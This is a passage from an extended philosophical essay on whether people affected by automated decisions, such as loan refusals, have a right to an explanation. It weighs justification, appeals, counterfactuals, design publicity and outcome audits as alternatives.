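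A bank could copy this arrangement by approving the applicants its model rates highest and sending the others to loan officers who never see the score. A refused applicant would get a reason from the officer who refused her and could dispute it. But the officer couldn't tell her why the model approved her neighbour and sent her to an interview. If the model sent most applicants from one part of town to the officers, those applicants would face more scrutiny and probably more refusals, even if each refusal came with a good explanation. The bank would still have to compare outcomes across groups, as Krishnan recommends.

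The arrangement may also reduce accuracy. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were right 72% of the time without an aid, while the better of the two realistic aids was right 85% of the time on the same task. If loan officers are similarly less accurate than the bank's model, they will refuse some people whom the model could have identified as good borrowers. London could fairly count those mistakes against the proposal. But if the loss of accuracy is small, an applicant may reasonably prefer a decision that somebody can explain to her, provided the loan officer can tell her the real reason.

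## Is an explanation a moral right, when people often cannot explain themselves?

A loan officer who rejects an application may not know the real reason. People who make decisions about others often act on an impression they couldn't put into words, then give a reason that sounds sensible. If applicants have always put up with this from people, it may seem unfair to demand more of a machine. It may also seem doubtful that anyone has a moral right to an explanation, whatever legal rights a parliament creates.

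### How well do people explain their own decisions?

In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues argued that many proposals for explainable AI apply a double standard. One of their examples is the House of Lords committee, which wanted to delay some uses of deep neural networks until the networks' decisions could be fully explained. Zerilli and colleagues reply that judges and managers can't fully explain their own decisions either.

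Their evidence includes a 2018 review by McEwen and colleagues, which found that most judges do their best to ignore what they have read about a case in the press, but that prejudicial publicity affects them about as much as it affects jurors. A judge would probably not mention this influence in their written reasons.

Zerilli and colleagues also question whether committees, whose members have to justify their views to each other, produce good reasons. They cite a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which people were more willing to let a stranger jump the queue for a photocopier if the stranger gave a reason, even "because I have to make copies". But the empty reason no longer helped when the stranger wanted to copy twenty pages instead of five, so the experiment is weak evidence about how a committee handles a serious decision.

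Other philosophers in this debate cite a more striking experiment, in which Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people two photographs and asked which face was more attractive. The researchers then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. A loan officer with the application in front of her would probably explain her decision more accurately, but the experiment shows that a confident explanation is weak evidence of the real reasons for a choice.

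The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes researchers who conclude that we delude ourselves when we think we understand human decision-makers. They argue that holding inscrutable algorithms to a higher standard could harm society if the algorithms are more accurate than people. The magazine rightly adds that there must be clear evidence of this greater accuracy.

Human explanations don't depend entirely on introspection, though. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), Lazar discusses the worry about after-the-fact rationalisation and points out that explanations also show what procedures officials followed and what evidence they used. A benefits claimant can find out whether anyone read her medical report without knowing anything about the caseworker's psychology.

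Despite their argument, Zerilli and colleagues think there should be a legal right to an explanation. They object to demands for the inner workings of a model. If Mary stays at home on a Saturday night, she can explain that she is saving for a house, and nobody expects her to describe what her neurons were doing. Similarly, they think an insurer could tell a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night. This is close to what Vredenburgh and Vaassen ask for. The remaining difficulty is whether such explanations are true. People often give false explanations of their own decisions, but that is a poor excuse for a bank that could check whether its model's explanations are true.

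### Reasons to ask more of machines

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that AI may be as transparent as people are, but argues that it may still need to be more transparent because the hidden processes behind human decisions are less dangerous. Those processes evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, so we know roughly what to expect from them. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different goals. Hill's extreme example is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, which no human official would decide to do. His more ordinary worry is that AI will develop new forms of racism and new ways to hide them, while human racism remains predictable.

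Hill's argument is a good reason to be careful with unfamiliar systems, but predictable human bias still harms its victims. If every loan officer in a town distrusts the same accent, an applicant who has it can't get a loan there. The argument also supports expert testing more than letters to applicants. An applicant is unlikely to recognise a kind of discrimination that nobody has seen before, even if the bank tells her which factors counted.

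A related worry is that one algorithm can decide about millions of people. Zerilli and colleagues answer that a supreme court's rulings also bind everyone, and that higher stakes call for more transparency whether a person or an algorithm decides. This addresses how many people are affected, but not the repetition of the same errors across cases. A bank's 500 loan officers will each make somewhat different mistakes, so an applicant whom one officer wrongly refuses might succeed with another. If a single model replaces the officers, she will get the same wrong answer at every branch.

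Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard on other grounds. One of their arguments uses the 2018 Lion Air crash, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the aircraft's stability system a false reading, and the system pushed the nose down. We could explain this the way we explain people's actions, by saying that the system "believed" the nose was too high. But preventing another crash required knowing that the design relied so heavily on one sensor. Engineers can inspect a system's design and change it in ways they cannot change a pilot's brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that we should by default make algorithms more transparent than people where feasible, though other considerations can override this default.

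The crash is a convincing case for giving investigators and engineers a more technical account of a machine's behavior than the kind of reason people give for their own. It doesn't show that passengers or loan applicants need the same account.

Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that some networks rely on combinations of inputs that match no human concept, so nobody can translate what these networks do into ordinary reasons. In that case, they say, we must explain the design instead. But the design of a large network includes billions of numbers that nobody can interpret. If Günther and Kasirzadeh are right about such networks, a bank has a reason not to use one for loans, since a longer explanation wouldn't help the applicant.

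Another difference between people and machines is that giving a reason can affect a person's later choices, while an explanation from LIME has no such effect on the network it describes. In follow-ups to the photograph experiment, people who had explained a choice they never made tended to make that choice when asked again. In a similar study by Thomas Strandberg and colleagues, people who received false feedback about their political views, and defended the views attributed to them, often still held those views a week later. Some philosophers of mind infer that giving a reason is partly a commitment. A loan officer who says she refused someone for a short credit history will face awkward questions if she approves a similar applicant with a shorter one the next day, so she has an incentive to decide later cases by the reason she gave.

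This helps later applicants more than it helps the applicant whom the officer refused for some other reason. A bank could also make the commitment for its model, by publishing the rule it says the model follows and reversing any decision that breaks it.

### One standard for people and machines

Fleur Jongepier and Esther Keymolen reject what they call the asymmetry thesis, the view that people have a special claim to an explanation when a machine rather than a person decides about them. They point out that people happily let navigation software choose their route. And if an overworked doctor tells a patient by phone that he needs heart surgery, without explaining why, the patient has as much to complain about as if a machine had made the decision. They also argue that no decision is purely automated, because people chose the training data, set the thresholds and decided to use the system.

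Zerilli and colleagues compare people with machines in order to ask less of machines. Jongepier and Keymolen use the comparison to ask more of people. They propose a general moral right to explanation, based on a person's ability to make plans and act on her own reasons. It applies when:

1. the missing knowledge matters to her central goals or way of life; and
2. some person or institution has that knowledge, or is responsible for her not having it.

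The heart patient meets both conditions. A driver who is late because nobody told him about a closed roundabout doesn't meet the first, and someone who knows nothing about Higgs particles doesn't meet the second, because nobody is to blame for that ignorance. On this view, automated decisions call for explanation more often only because people tend to understand them less. *The Right to Explanation* and Vaassen's argument also cover human bureaucracies, so the case for explanation doesn't depend on a double standard.

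The two conditions seem to grant the right too widely. A woman who leaves her husband upsets his most important plans and knows why she is leaving, but many people would say she may keep her reasons to herself. Vredenburgh avoids this problem by limiting the right to a claim against powerful institutions that people can't realistically avoid.

Automation may still be distinctive. Pamuk accepts that a human agency can also control people by telling them what to change, but thinks an algorithm's advice is less likely to make intuitive sense. A mother who follows it to keep her child may feel alienated from her own actions. That seems likely, but the difference is one of degree, because a mother whose caseworker insists on a baffling rule has the same complaint.

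### Is the right superfluous or impossible?

Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. They consider a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on public reason, and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system. They conclude that such a right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people want from it.

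Some of the best-known cases support the first charge. A background-check company confused Catherine Taylor with someone else. A right to see and correct her file would have protected her, even without an explanation of how the company's software worked. But that remedy works only if the mistake is in the data. The Australians who received false welfare debts could have checked every figure in their files without finding the error, which was in the rule for averaging their income.

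The objection that an explanation may be impossible to give is weaker than it sounds. A restaurant may be unable to tell a customer with an allergy what is in a sauce because its supplier won't say. The customer still has a claim to know, since the restaurant could have bought a different sauce. A bank likewise chooses its model. France's Constitutional Council applied this reasoning to the state when it ruled that officials may not rely solely on an algorithm they can't explain. An explanation is therefore usually possible, though the bank may lose some accuracy by using a model it can explain. If that loss were very large, it could still outweigh the right.

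The objection that an alternative would work better is potentially the most damaging, because Vredenburgh's argument requires explanations to protect people better than the alternatives would. But an alternative may protect most people better and leave some unprotected. Suppose a bank offers every refused applicant a review by a second officer. This might correct more mistakes than explanations would, but an applicant with an unusual medical history wouldn't know the history was relevant and so wouldn't mention it.

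Karlan and Kugelberg also object that advocates of a right to explanation single out automated decisions when similar areas of social and natural science policy need just as much justification. Governments approve vaccines and set pollution limits on evidence that few citizens could follow. The objection is fair against anyone who demands that the public understand a whole system. It has less force for individual decisions, because a pollution limit applies to everyone in the same way, while a refusal is a judgment about one applicant.

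### Does rarity defeat a right?

Karlan and Kugelberg grant that an explanation is sometimes necessary, for example when nothing else would reveal that a decision about a particular person was unjustified. They think such cases are "too rare and scattered" to ground something as weighty as a right.

The rarity of mistakes isn't enough reason to deny people a right to an explanation. Most people whom courts convict are guilty, but legal systems commonly let any of them appeal, because nobody can tell in advance which convictions are mistaken. Likewise, an applicant refused because of a hidden mistake needs an explanation to find it, so she couldn't use a right that required her to show the mistake first.

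How much rarity matters depends on the cost. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people a year, and 50 of those refusals rest on mistakes that only an explanation would reveal. If each explanation costs $2, explaining every refusal costs $20,000. Perhaps only one in five of the 50 people recognises the mistake, so the lender pays $2,000 for each one it corrects. That seems reasonable if the loan would have bought someone a house. If each explanation needs $200 of an expert's time, the price rises to $200,000 per correction, and the money would probably do more good elsewhere. (This ignores applicants who learn something useful from a correct refusal, since Karlan and Kugelberg would say they could learn it in other ways.)

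In an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Vredenburgh said that calling something a right means that only very high costs could justify not providing it. The $200 case shows how the costs could get that high.

The claim that these cases are "scattered" is harder to answer. A right has to apply to some class of decisions that people can identify beforehand. If the cases that need explanations turn up unpredictably across banking, medicine, policing and dating apps, no sensible class contains most of them. Cordasco and Véliz similarly find that legality, fairness and trust each justify some explanations. This scatter counts heavily against a right to have every significant automated decision explained. A narrower right could still be justified, such as a right to have refusals of credit or welfare benefits explained, where decisions are alike, the stakes are high and people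 have few alternatives. Karlan and Kugelberg deny the right only "in most cases", so they might be able to accept this narrower one.

### Can a company supply the reasons its model lacks?

In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Elanor Taylor (2023) argues that people often want a kind of explanation that automated systems can't give. In one of her examples, a lender refuses someone a mortgage because her loan history is too short. The applicant learns from this reason what made the difference, and perhaps what to change. But she may also ask why her loan history counted. Its length might indicate how responsibly she uses credit, or it might merely correlate with wealth, which would make it a less fair basis for a refusal.

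Taylor thinks answering this requires a reason explanation, which gives the decision-maker's own motivation for counting that factor. A model has no motivations, so she argues that asking it for its reasons is like asking a cloud to explain why it rained on you.

She sees two further obstacles to a right. It may be impossible to determine reliably what made the difference to an opaque system's decision, and the right would subject institutions to far more scrutiny than bank managers ever faced. Neither obstacle seems decisive for lending. Huang and Grote report that, under certain conditions, counterfactual explanations can capture the factors that made the difference. American lenders have also had to give specific reasons for refusals since the 1970s, when people made most of those decisions. The burden could be much greater for a video platform that recommends millions of clips an hour.

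The applicant's question about her loan history has two parts, and neither requires the model to have reasons. The first is whether people with longer histories repay more often than equally rich people with shorter ones, which the lender can investigate in its records. The second is why the lender is willing to refuse people on this basis, which is a question about its policy.

Taylor considers whether a system might have reasons "by proxy", namely those of the company that uses it, and replies that companies usually keep those reasons hidden too. They often do, but this is a strange objection to a right that is partly meant to make companies disclose their reasons. She accepts that if a company became more open, people could reasonably ask for its reasons.

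An article on Verfassungsblog, a blog about constitutional law, applies a similar idea to public agencies. It recommends keeping the standard of explanation that human officials already have to meet. The agency then remains fully responsible for its decisions, however it makes them, and people can question the agency in ordinary language.

This rightly stops an agency from blaming its software, but taking responsibility for a decision doesn't show what caused it. Suppose a model refuses an applicant because of a combination of factors nobody at the bank has noticed. The bank can explain why it bought the model and defend its lending policy, but it can't have had a reason for using a combination it didn't know about. If it writes "insufficient loan history" because its policy mentions loan history, it is giving a plausible reason without knowing the real cause, as people did with the swapped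 photographs, and it has less excuse. To give a reason for the refusal, the bank has to find out which factors made the difference, then either defend using them or change the decision.

Taylor recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes instead. If a system consistently favours the rich or makes sentencing more racist, that is enough reason to act, whether or not anyone can explain why. She compares this to the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than what misogynists think. The journalists who investigated COMPAS took much the same approach.

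But Taylor admits it is unclear how well outcomes can serve all the purposes of explanation, including autonomy. An applicant can't work out what to do about her own mortgage from figures on who gets one. Sometimes there is no relevant outcome to examine. As *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* points out, if a judge keeps a defendant in jail because an algorithm predicts that police will rearrest him, there is no fact about what he would have done if released, so he can't use the outcome to show that the judge was wrong. If he knows the grounds for the decision, he can dispute them, for instance by arguing that moving house twice after losing his job is a poor reason to keep him in jail.

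## Would justification, appeal or auditing serve people better?

A defendant who disputes the grounds for keeping him in jail wants an explanation mainly to help him persuade the judge to release him. The refused loan applicant may likewise care less about how the model produced her score than about whether the refusal was right and whether she can get it reversed. Some critics of explainable AI conclude that institutions should address these concerns directly, by justifying their decisions, hearing appeals or checking their systems' results.

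### Showing that a decision is right

Defenders of algorithmic justifiability want people to understand why a decision is correct, if it is, whether or not they learn how the system reached it. Some argue that every good reason for wanting transparency is really a reason for wanting justification.

Suppose Dave has late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years but would probably spoil his enjoyment of food, and he sees little point in living without the meals he shares with his community. His doctor leans towards chemotherapy. An AI system recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnicity, which correlates with some of the facts that make palliative care right for him. If the doctor learns only that the system considered his ethnicity, she can't tell whether the recommendation is right and might reject good advice. A justification would remind her how much food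 matters to Dave.

These philosophers imagine a second model, trained on the relevant field and on moral philosophy, that writes an argument for the first model's output. The argument need not match how the first model reached that output. A doctor or loan officer reads the argument and accepts the output only if the argument is sound.

They think this would serve the refused applicant better in three ways. She could plan by meeting reasonable standards, such as a good credit score and a steady job, instead of adapting to a model's quirks. To challenge a refusal, she would have to show that it failed those standards, and how the model worked would not matter. She could also trust the bank more, because a bad decision is hard to defend without factual errors or bad reasoning, which a competent loan officer can catch.

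This relies heavily on the loan officer. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations as without them, so officers may not catch as many bad arguments as the proposal requires. And if the applicant meets the stated standard but the model refuses her again, somebody has to overrule the model, and a bank that automates its refusals has nobody to do that.

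In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) reach a similar conclusion. They use a distinction close to Vredenburgh's, between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which justify the act. For example, John donates blood to find out whether he has a contagious disease, because he knows the blood service will test for it. This motivates him but doesn't justify the donation, since his doctor could test him without putting anyone else at risk. In their view, tools like LIME are meant to reveal a model's motivating reasons but fail to do so. The tools don't supply normative reasons either, because a weight in an approximate model doesn't show that a refusal was right.

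They compare justification to an appeal in the American federal courts. The appeals judge normally examines the reasons the trial judge gave, without asking what actually led to the decision. An institution could defend an algorithm's decisions in the same way. Suppose Tom is 57th in a queue of 100 people for a kidney. The first 50 places all go to White patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the last 50 to Black patients in their twenties who are in good health. Even without looking inside the algorithm, it is hard to see how anyone could justify Tom's place.

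But few cases are so extreme. Babic and colleagues also suggest that society may want race never to influence such decisions, whatever the consequences. Checking whether it did requires causal information, which a list of good reasons for Tom's place would not supply. They admit that an appeals court would care about evidence of a bribe even if the trial judge's stated reasons were sound.

Another of their examples has the same problem. They imagine a transparent and otherwise fair algorithm for organ donations that reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. They use it to show, correctly, that understanding a system can destroy trust in it. But the example also shows why people want to understand systems, since the official justification would never have mentioned cars.

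### A respectable reason for every refusal

An institution that only has to give good reasons may be able to find some for almost any decision. Zhou and Joachims, in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, point out that most research on explanations assumes designers act in good faith, which may not be true when someone is auditing them. According to *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), a company that wants explanations nobody can contest doesn't have to rig an explanation method, because it already chooses the method and its settings, influences the exact boundary between approval and refusal, and sometimes chooses the comparison data.

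A company that writes justifications has even more freedom, because the justifications don't have to match anything in the model. Suppose a bank refuses a Black applicant with a credit score of 680 and says it requires at least 720. A cautious lender might well set that minimum. But the bank approves similar white applicants with scores as low as 660, which would also be a reasonable minimum. It can therefore give a sensible reason for approving or refusing anyone who scores between 660 and 720.

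The more criteria a bank uses, the more easily it can justify either decision. Suppose reasonable lenders ask for a credit history of between two and five years, and cap debt payments at between 36% and 43% of income. If an applicant has a score of 700, a four-year history and debt payments of 40%, the bank can give three respectable reasons to refuse her and three to approve her.

In the case of the two minimum scores, defenders of justifiability reply that explaining one refusal wouldn't reveal the double standard either, so someone has to compare the bank's reasons across many applicants. But if the applicant learned that she would have got the loan had she been white, her case alone would give her strong evidence of a double standard. The defenders answer that, because of past injustice, race can help predict repayment, and even a fair procedure would pick this up. But American law forbids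 lenders to discriminate by race, so she would still want to know.

They also argue that fairness depends on the standards the loan officer applies, whatever the model does. An officer might require a score of 700 from everyone, while the model has a hidden threshold of 710 for Indian applicants. If no Indian applicant scores between 700 and 710, the officer has treated everybody alike. If one scores 705, the officer will notice that the stated reason for refusing him is false. That seems right if the officer checks, but an officer who handles a hundred files a day may not.

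If a bank had to state its reasons in advance, it would have much less room to rationalise a decision afterwards. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, use "justification" for the norms and values that guide the use of a system, rather than a text generated to rationalise one output. Their examples are for a system that Austria's employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers. One sheet sets out arguments on both sides about whether a wrong rating could harm people, and another lists the ethical principles behind the system. They think a person affected by a decision should be able to trigger a review if the organisation says its algorithm ignores race but the decision looks racially biased.

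A bank that published a minimum score of 700 could not easily refuse one applicant for having less than 720 and approve another with 660. Applicants would still need a way to check whether the bank had followed its rule.

### What an appeal needs

Huang and Grote call a decision contestable if the person it concerns gets information that would support a demand to reverse it. The information has to show a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, but it doesn't have to prove that the decision was wrong.

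On their account, justification concerns the use of a model for everyone, and the institution has to provide it. In an appeal, the applicant suspects that the bank made a mistake in her own case and has to find it, though the bank may prefer that she didn't. Recourse also concerns her own case, but it is about what she should change, on the assumption that the refusal was sound.

Improving a future application and contesting a past decision therefore usually require different facts. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a company would have hired Kenji if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. The first fact helps him with his next application, and the second gives him grounds to contest the rejection. A program that looks for the smallest change might report only the first. They argue that Kenji should be able to rely on any counterfactual about a factor the company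 must not use, even if a smaller change would also have got him the job.

Someone has to look for those counterfactuals, though, and changing one factor at a time isn't always enough. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were both. Testers therefore have to try combinations of factors. If each forbidden factor has one alternative, there are seven combinations to test for three factors and 1,023 for ten.

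Even the right counterfactual may not be enough for an appeal. Kyle Behm would have needed to know that he lost the jobs because of his personality test, that his bipolar disorder explained his score, and that the disorder didn't affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to show the last point. Another applicant with the same score might have no such evidence, so the same counterfactual could support one appeal and be useless for another.

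Counterfactuals are also an unreliable way to find mistakes in the data. Huang and Grote imagine a bank that uses out-of-date figures and refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debts seem too high for her income. If the bank tells her that she would have qualified with debts below 40% of her income, and she knows they are 30%, she will spot the mistake. But if it tells her that a larger deposit would have been enough, she may start saving instead. It would be much simpler for the bank to show her its figures and ask whether they are right.

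For other errors, they propose letting people query the model themselves. The applicant would enter altered versions of her application and see the model's decision on each, so she could test her own suspicions instead of relying on the bank to choose a counterfactual. The bank would have to limit the number of queries, because with enough answers someone could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information.

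She would then have to decide whether to start with the factors she most suspects or spread her queries across different kinds of factor, such as personal details and finances. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient with unexplained headaches, who knows their own life better than any doctor but doesn't know which part of it is causing the pain. They therefore also want caseworkers to help, and suggest publishing which features matter most on average.

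This proposal is good for someone who already suspects something but much weaker for someone who doesn't, because ten queries leave most of a model with 100 features untested. Huang and Grote also warn that people who learn how a model works can game it, and that privileged people are usually better able to do this.

### Was this refusal the mistake?

A loan applicant may find an error in a bank's model and still have no grounds to contest its decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) shows this by distinguishing two ways a refusal can be wrong. A refusal is normatively incorrect if the applicant would have repaid, which nobody can observe when the bank decides. It is epistemically incorrect if people with her features are likely enough to repay to meet the bank's own standard.

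Let p(x) be the true chance that someone with features x will repay, p̂(x) the model's estimate of it, and τ the chance the bank requires. If x̃ is the information the bank has on file, which may be wrong, then a refusal is epistemically incorrect when

p(x) > τ but p̂(x̃) ≤ τ

In their example, x is a number between 0 and 1, such as a savings score. The true chance of repaying equals x, and the bank requires more than 0.5. The model's estimate is 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise. The table applies these formulas to four applicants whose data are correct.

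| Savings score | True chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | Approve | Refuse |
| 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.52 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | Refuse | Approve |

A counterfactual can reveal an error in the model without giving the applicant grounds to have her refusal overturned. The applicant with 0.20 could learn that the bank would have approved her with 0.26, and she may reasonably think that such a small difference shouldn't matter. But the model's error is that it approves people with 0.26, who are also unlikely to repay, so her own refusal was correct. The applicant with 0.80, whom the model would have approved with 0.74, does have grounds to have her refusal overturned, because she should have got the loan.

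Freiesleben and colleagues found a similar case in real German credit data. Their model refused someone who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. That looks absurd, since borrowing more shouldn't make anyone a safer customer. Yet the mistake could be the approval at the higher amount. (They had let the model, a decision tree, grow without limit, so it was unusually likely to have such quirks.)

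They argue that other evidence is a better basis for an appeal. An applicant can show that the bank's data were wrong and that the same model approves her when given the correct data. Or she can offer relevant facts that the model never considered, as a student accused of cheating might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. She would then have to persuade the bank that these facts change her chance of repaying, because its model can't take them into account.

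Their third kind of evidence is disagreement among models. Suppose the bank could have trained 100 equally good models, of which 70 would refuse her and 30 would approve her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models get her case wrong, so a bank that picks one at random has at least a 30% chance of picking one of those. This doesn't mean her refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong, because if refusing her was correct, all 70 models that refused her were right. The disagreement is a good reason for a person to look at her case, but a weaker reason to give her the loan.

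Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR arguably already gives people access to all this evidence. The case is clearest for new facts, since Article 22 lets people give their point of view. The regulation less clearly implies a duty to train 100 models.

Under their definitions, the bank has to meet its own standard. An applicant who thinks the bank is too cautious, or that the data reflect past discrimination, has to object to the standard itself.

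### Publishing the design

To judge the bank's standard, people need to know what it is. Loi and colleagues propose design publicity, which would give the public what it needs to judge whether a system's decisions are justified. It is similar to Pamuk's system-level justification but covers private companies too. A bank would publish:

- its goal and the limits on it, such as making a profit without discriminating by race;
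- how it translated these into something measurable, for instance by counting a payment 90 days late as a default;
- how well the model performs, and on what data the bank tested it; and
- proof that it applies the same model to everyone.

One example is a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. The supplier might have to disclose that it treats stopping an innocent fan and admitting a terrorist as equally bad. Security experts could then object that admitting a terrorist is far worse. An explanation of why the system stopped a particular fan would not tell him how the supplier had weighed the two errors.

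Loi and colleagues also argue that if a system's goals and performance are justified and the bank applies it consistently, then every individual decision is justified, including those based on wrong predictions. They take this from Rawls's idea that what people receive is just if it results from just institutions. No model can predict perfectly, and collecting more information may cost too much or invade people's privacy. On this view, if the bank refuses a loan to an applicant who would have repaid it, she has been unlucky, but the bank has not treated her unjustly.

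She might ask the bank for an exception. Loi and colleagues reply that if everyone who wanted an exception got one, the system would no longer achieve the goals that justify it. And exceptions for only a few would be unfair, as when a hospital allocates scarce treatment by lottery but gives it to the head physician's son without a draw.

The reply is a good objection to favouritism, but not to hearing new evidence. A bank can treat applicants consistently by letting all of them submit facts that its model ignores and assessing those facts by the same rule. The argument from luck also covers only mistakes the bank couldn't reasonably have avoided. If the bank counted a stranger's debts as the applicant's, it could have asked her to check the file.

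Publishing everything about a model also has drawbacks. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, de Laat (2017) considers the loss of privacy if datasets become public, the danger that people will game the system, and the harm to companies' competitive position. He concludes that, at least for now, only oversight bodies should get full transparency.

### Checking the outcomes

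An oversight body can learn a lot without explaining any individual decision. To catch the bank with two minimum scores, an auditor could compare its approval rates by race among applicants who scored between 660 and 720. The applicant who received a sensible letter about her score of 680 could not have done this, because she saw only her own letter.

An audit can also reveal that a model predicts the wrong thing. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that an American healthcare system used to allocate extra resources to patients. It used expected medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same expected costs, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Its cost predictions were accurate, and the researchers found the problem only by comparing those predictions with how ill the patients were.

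Appeals by individuals are a poor way to correct faults like these. In the Netherlands, an algorithm for assessing childcare benefits disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Families who tried to challenge it were told that officials couldn't access its inputs. Kolářová and Schmude argue that governing institutions should be responsible for checking whether such decisions are legitimate, because individual challenges can't resolve a systemic problem.

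Audits work best on large groups. Suppose a bank normally refuses 30% of applicants, and refuses 8 of the 20 who belong to a small minority. That is 40%, but chance alone would produce at least 8 refusals more than one time in five. If the bank refused 800 out of 2,000, chance could not plausibly explain the difference. An auditor who checks combinations of characteristics, such as race, sex and age together, soon has to work with groups as small as 20.

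An audit can also show a gap without showing its cause. Babic and colleagues imagine a flu outbreak in which doctors treat the sickest patients first and turn away Black patients four times as often as white ones. The same refusal rates could arise because white patients really are sicker, in which case the rule may still be defensible. They could also arise because the doctors' measure of sickness misses illness in Black patients, in which case the doctors need a better measure.

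### The single wrong decision

If a bank refuses 10,000 people in a year and one applicant's file lists someone else's debts, that mistake barely changes the figures an auditor sees. The applicant can still find it if the bank shows her the file.

She has much less chance if the data are correct. Suppose the model refuses her because she recently changed address and opened a joint account, a combination that usually signals money trouble. She did both because she moved in with her father to look after him. The bank's published standards are reasonable, it treats every group alike, and its letter cites a good reason for caution, her short credit history. She could appeal with new evidence, but she has no reason to mention her father. She could query the model, but she would probably ask about her income and debts. A caseworker who had seen similar refusals might guess the cause. Otherwise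 the applicant would need a faithful explanation to know what to put in the appeal.
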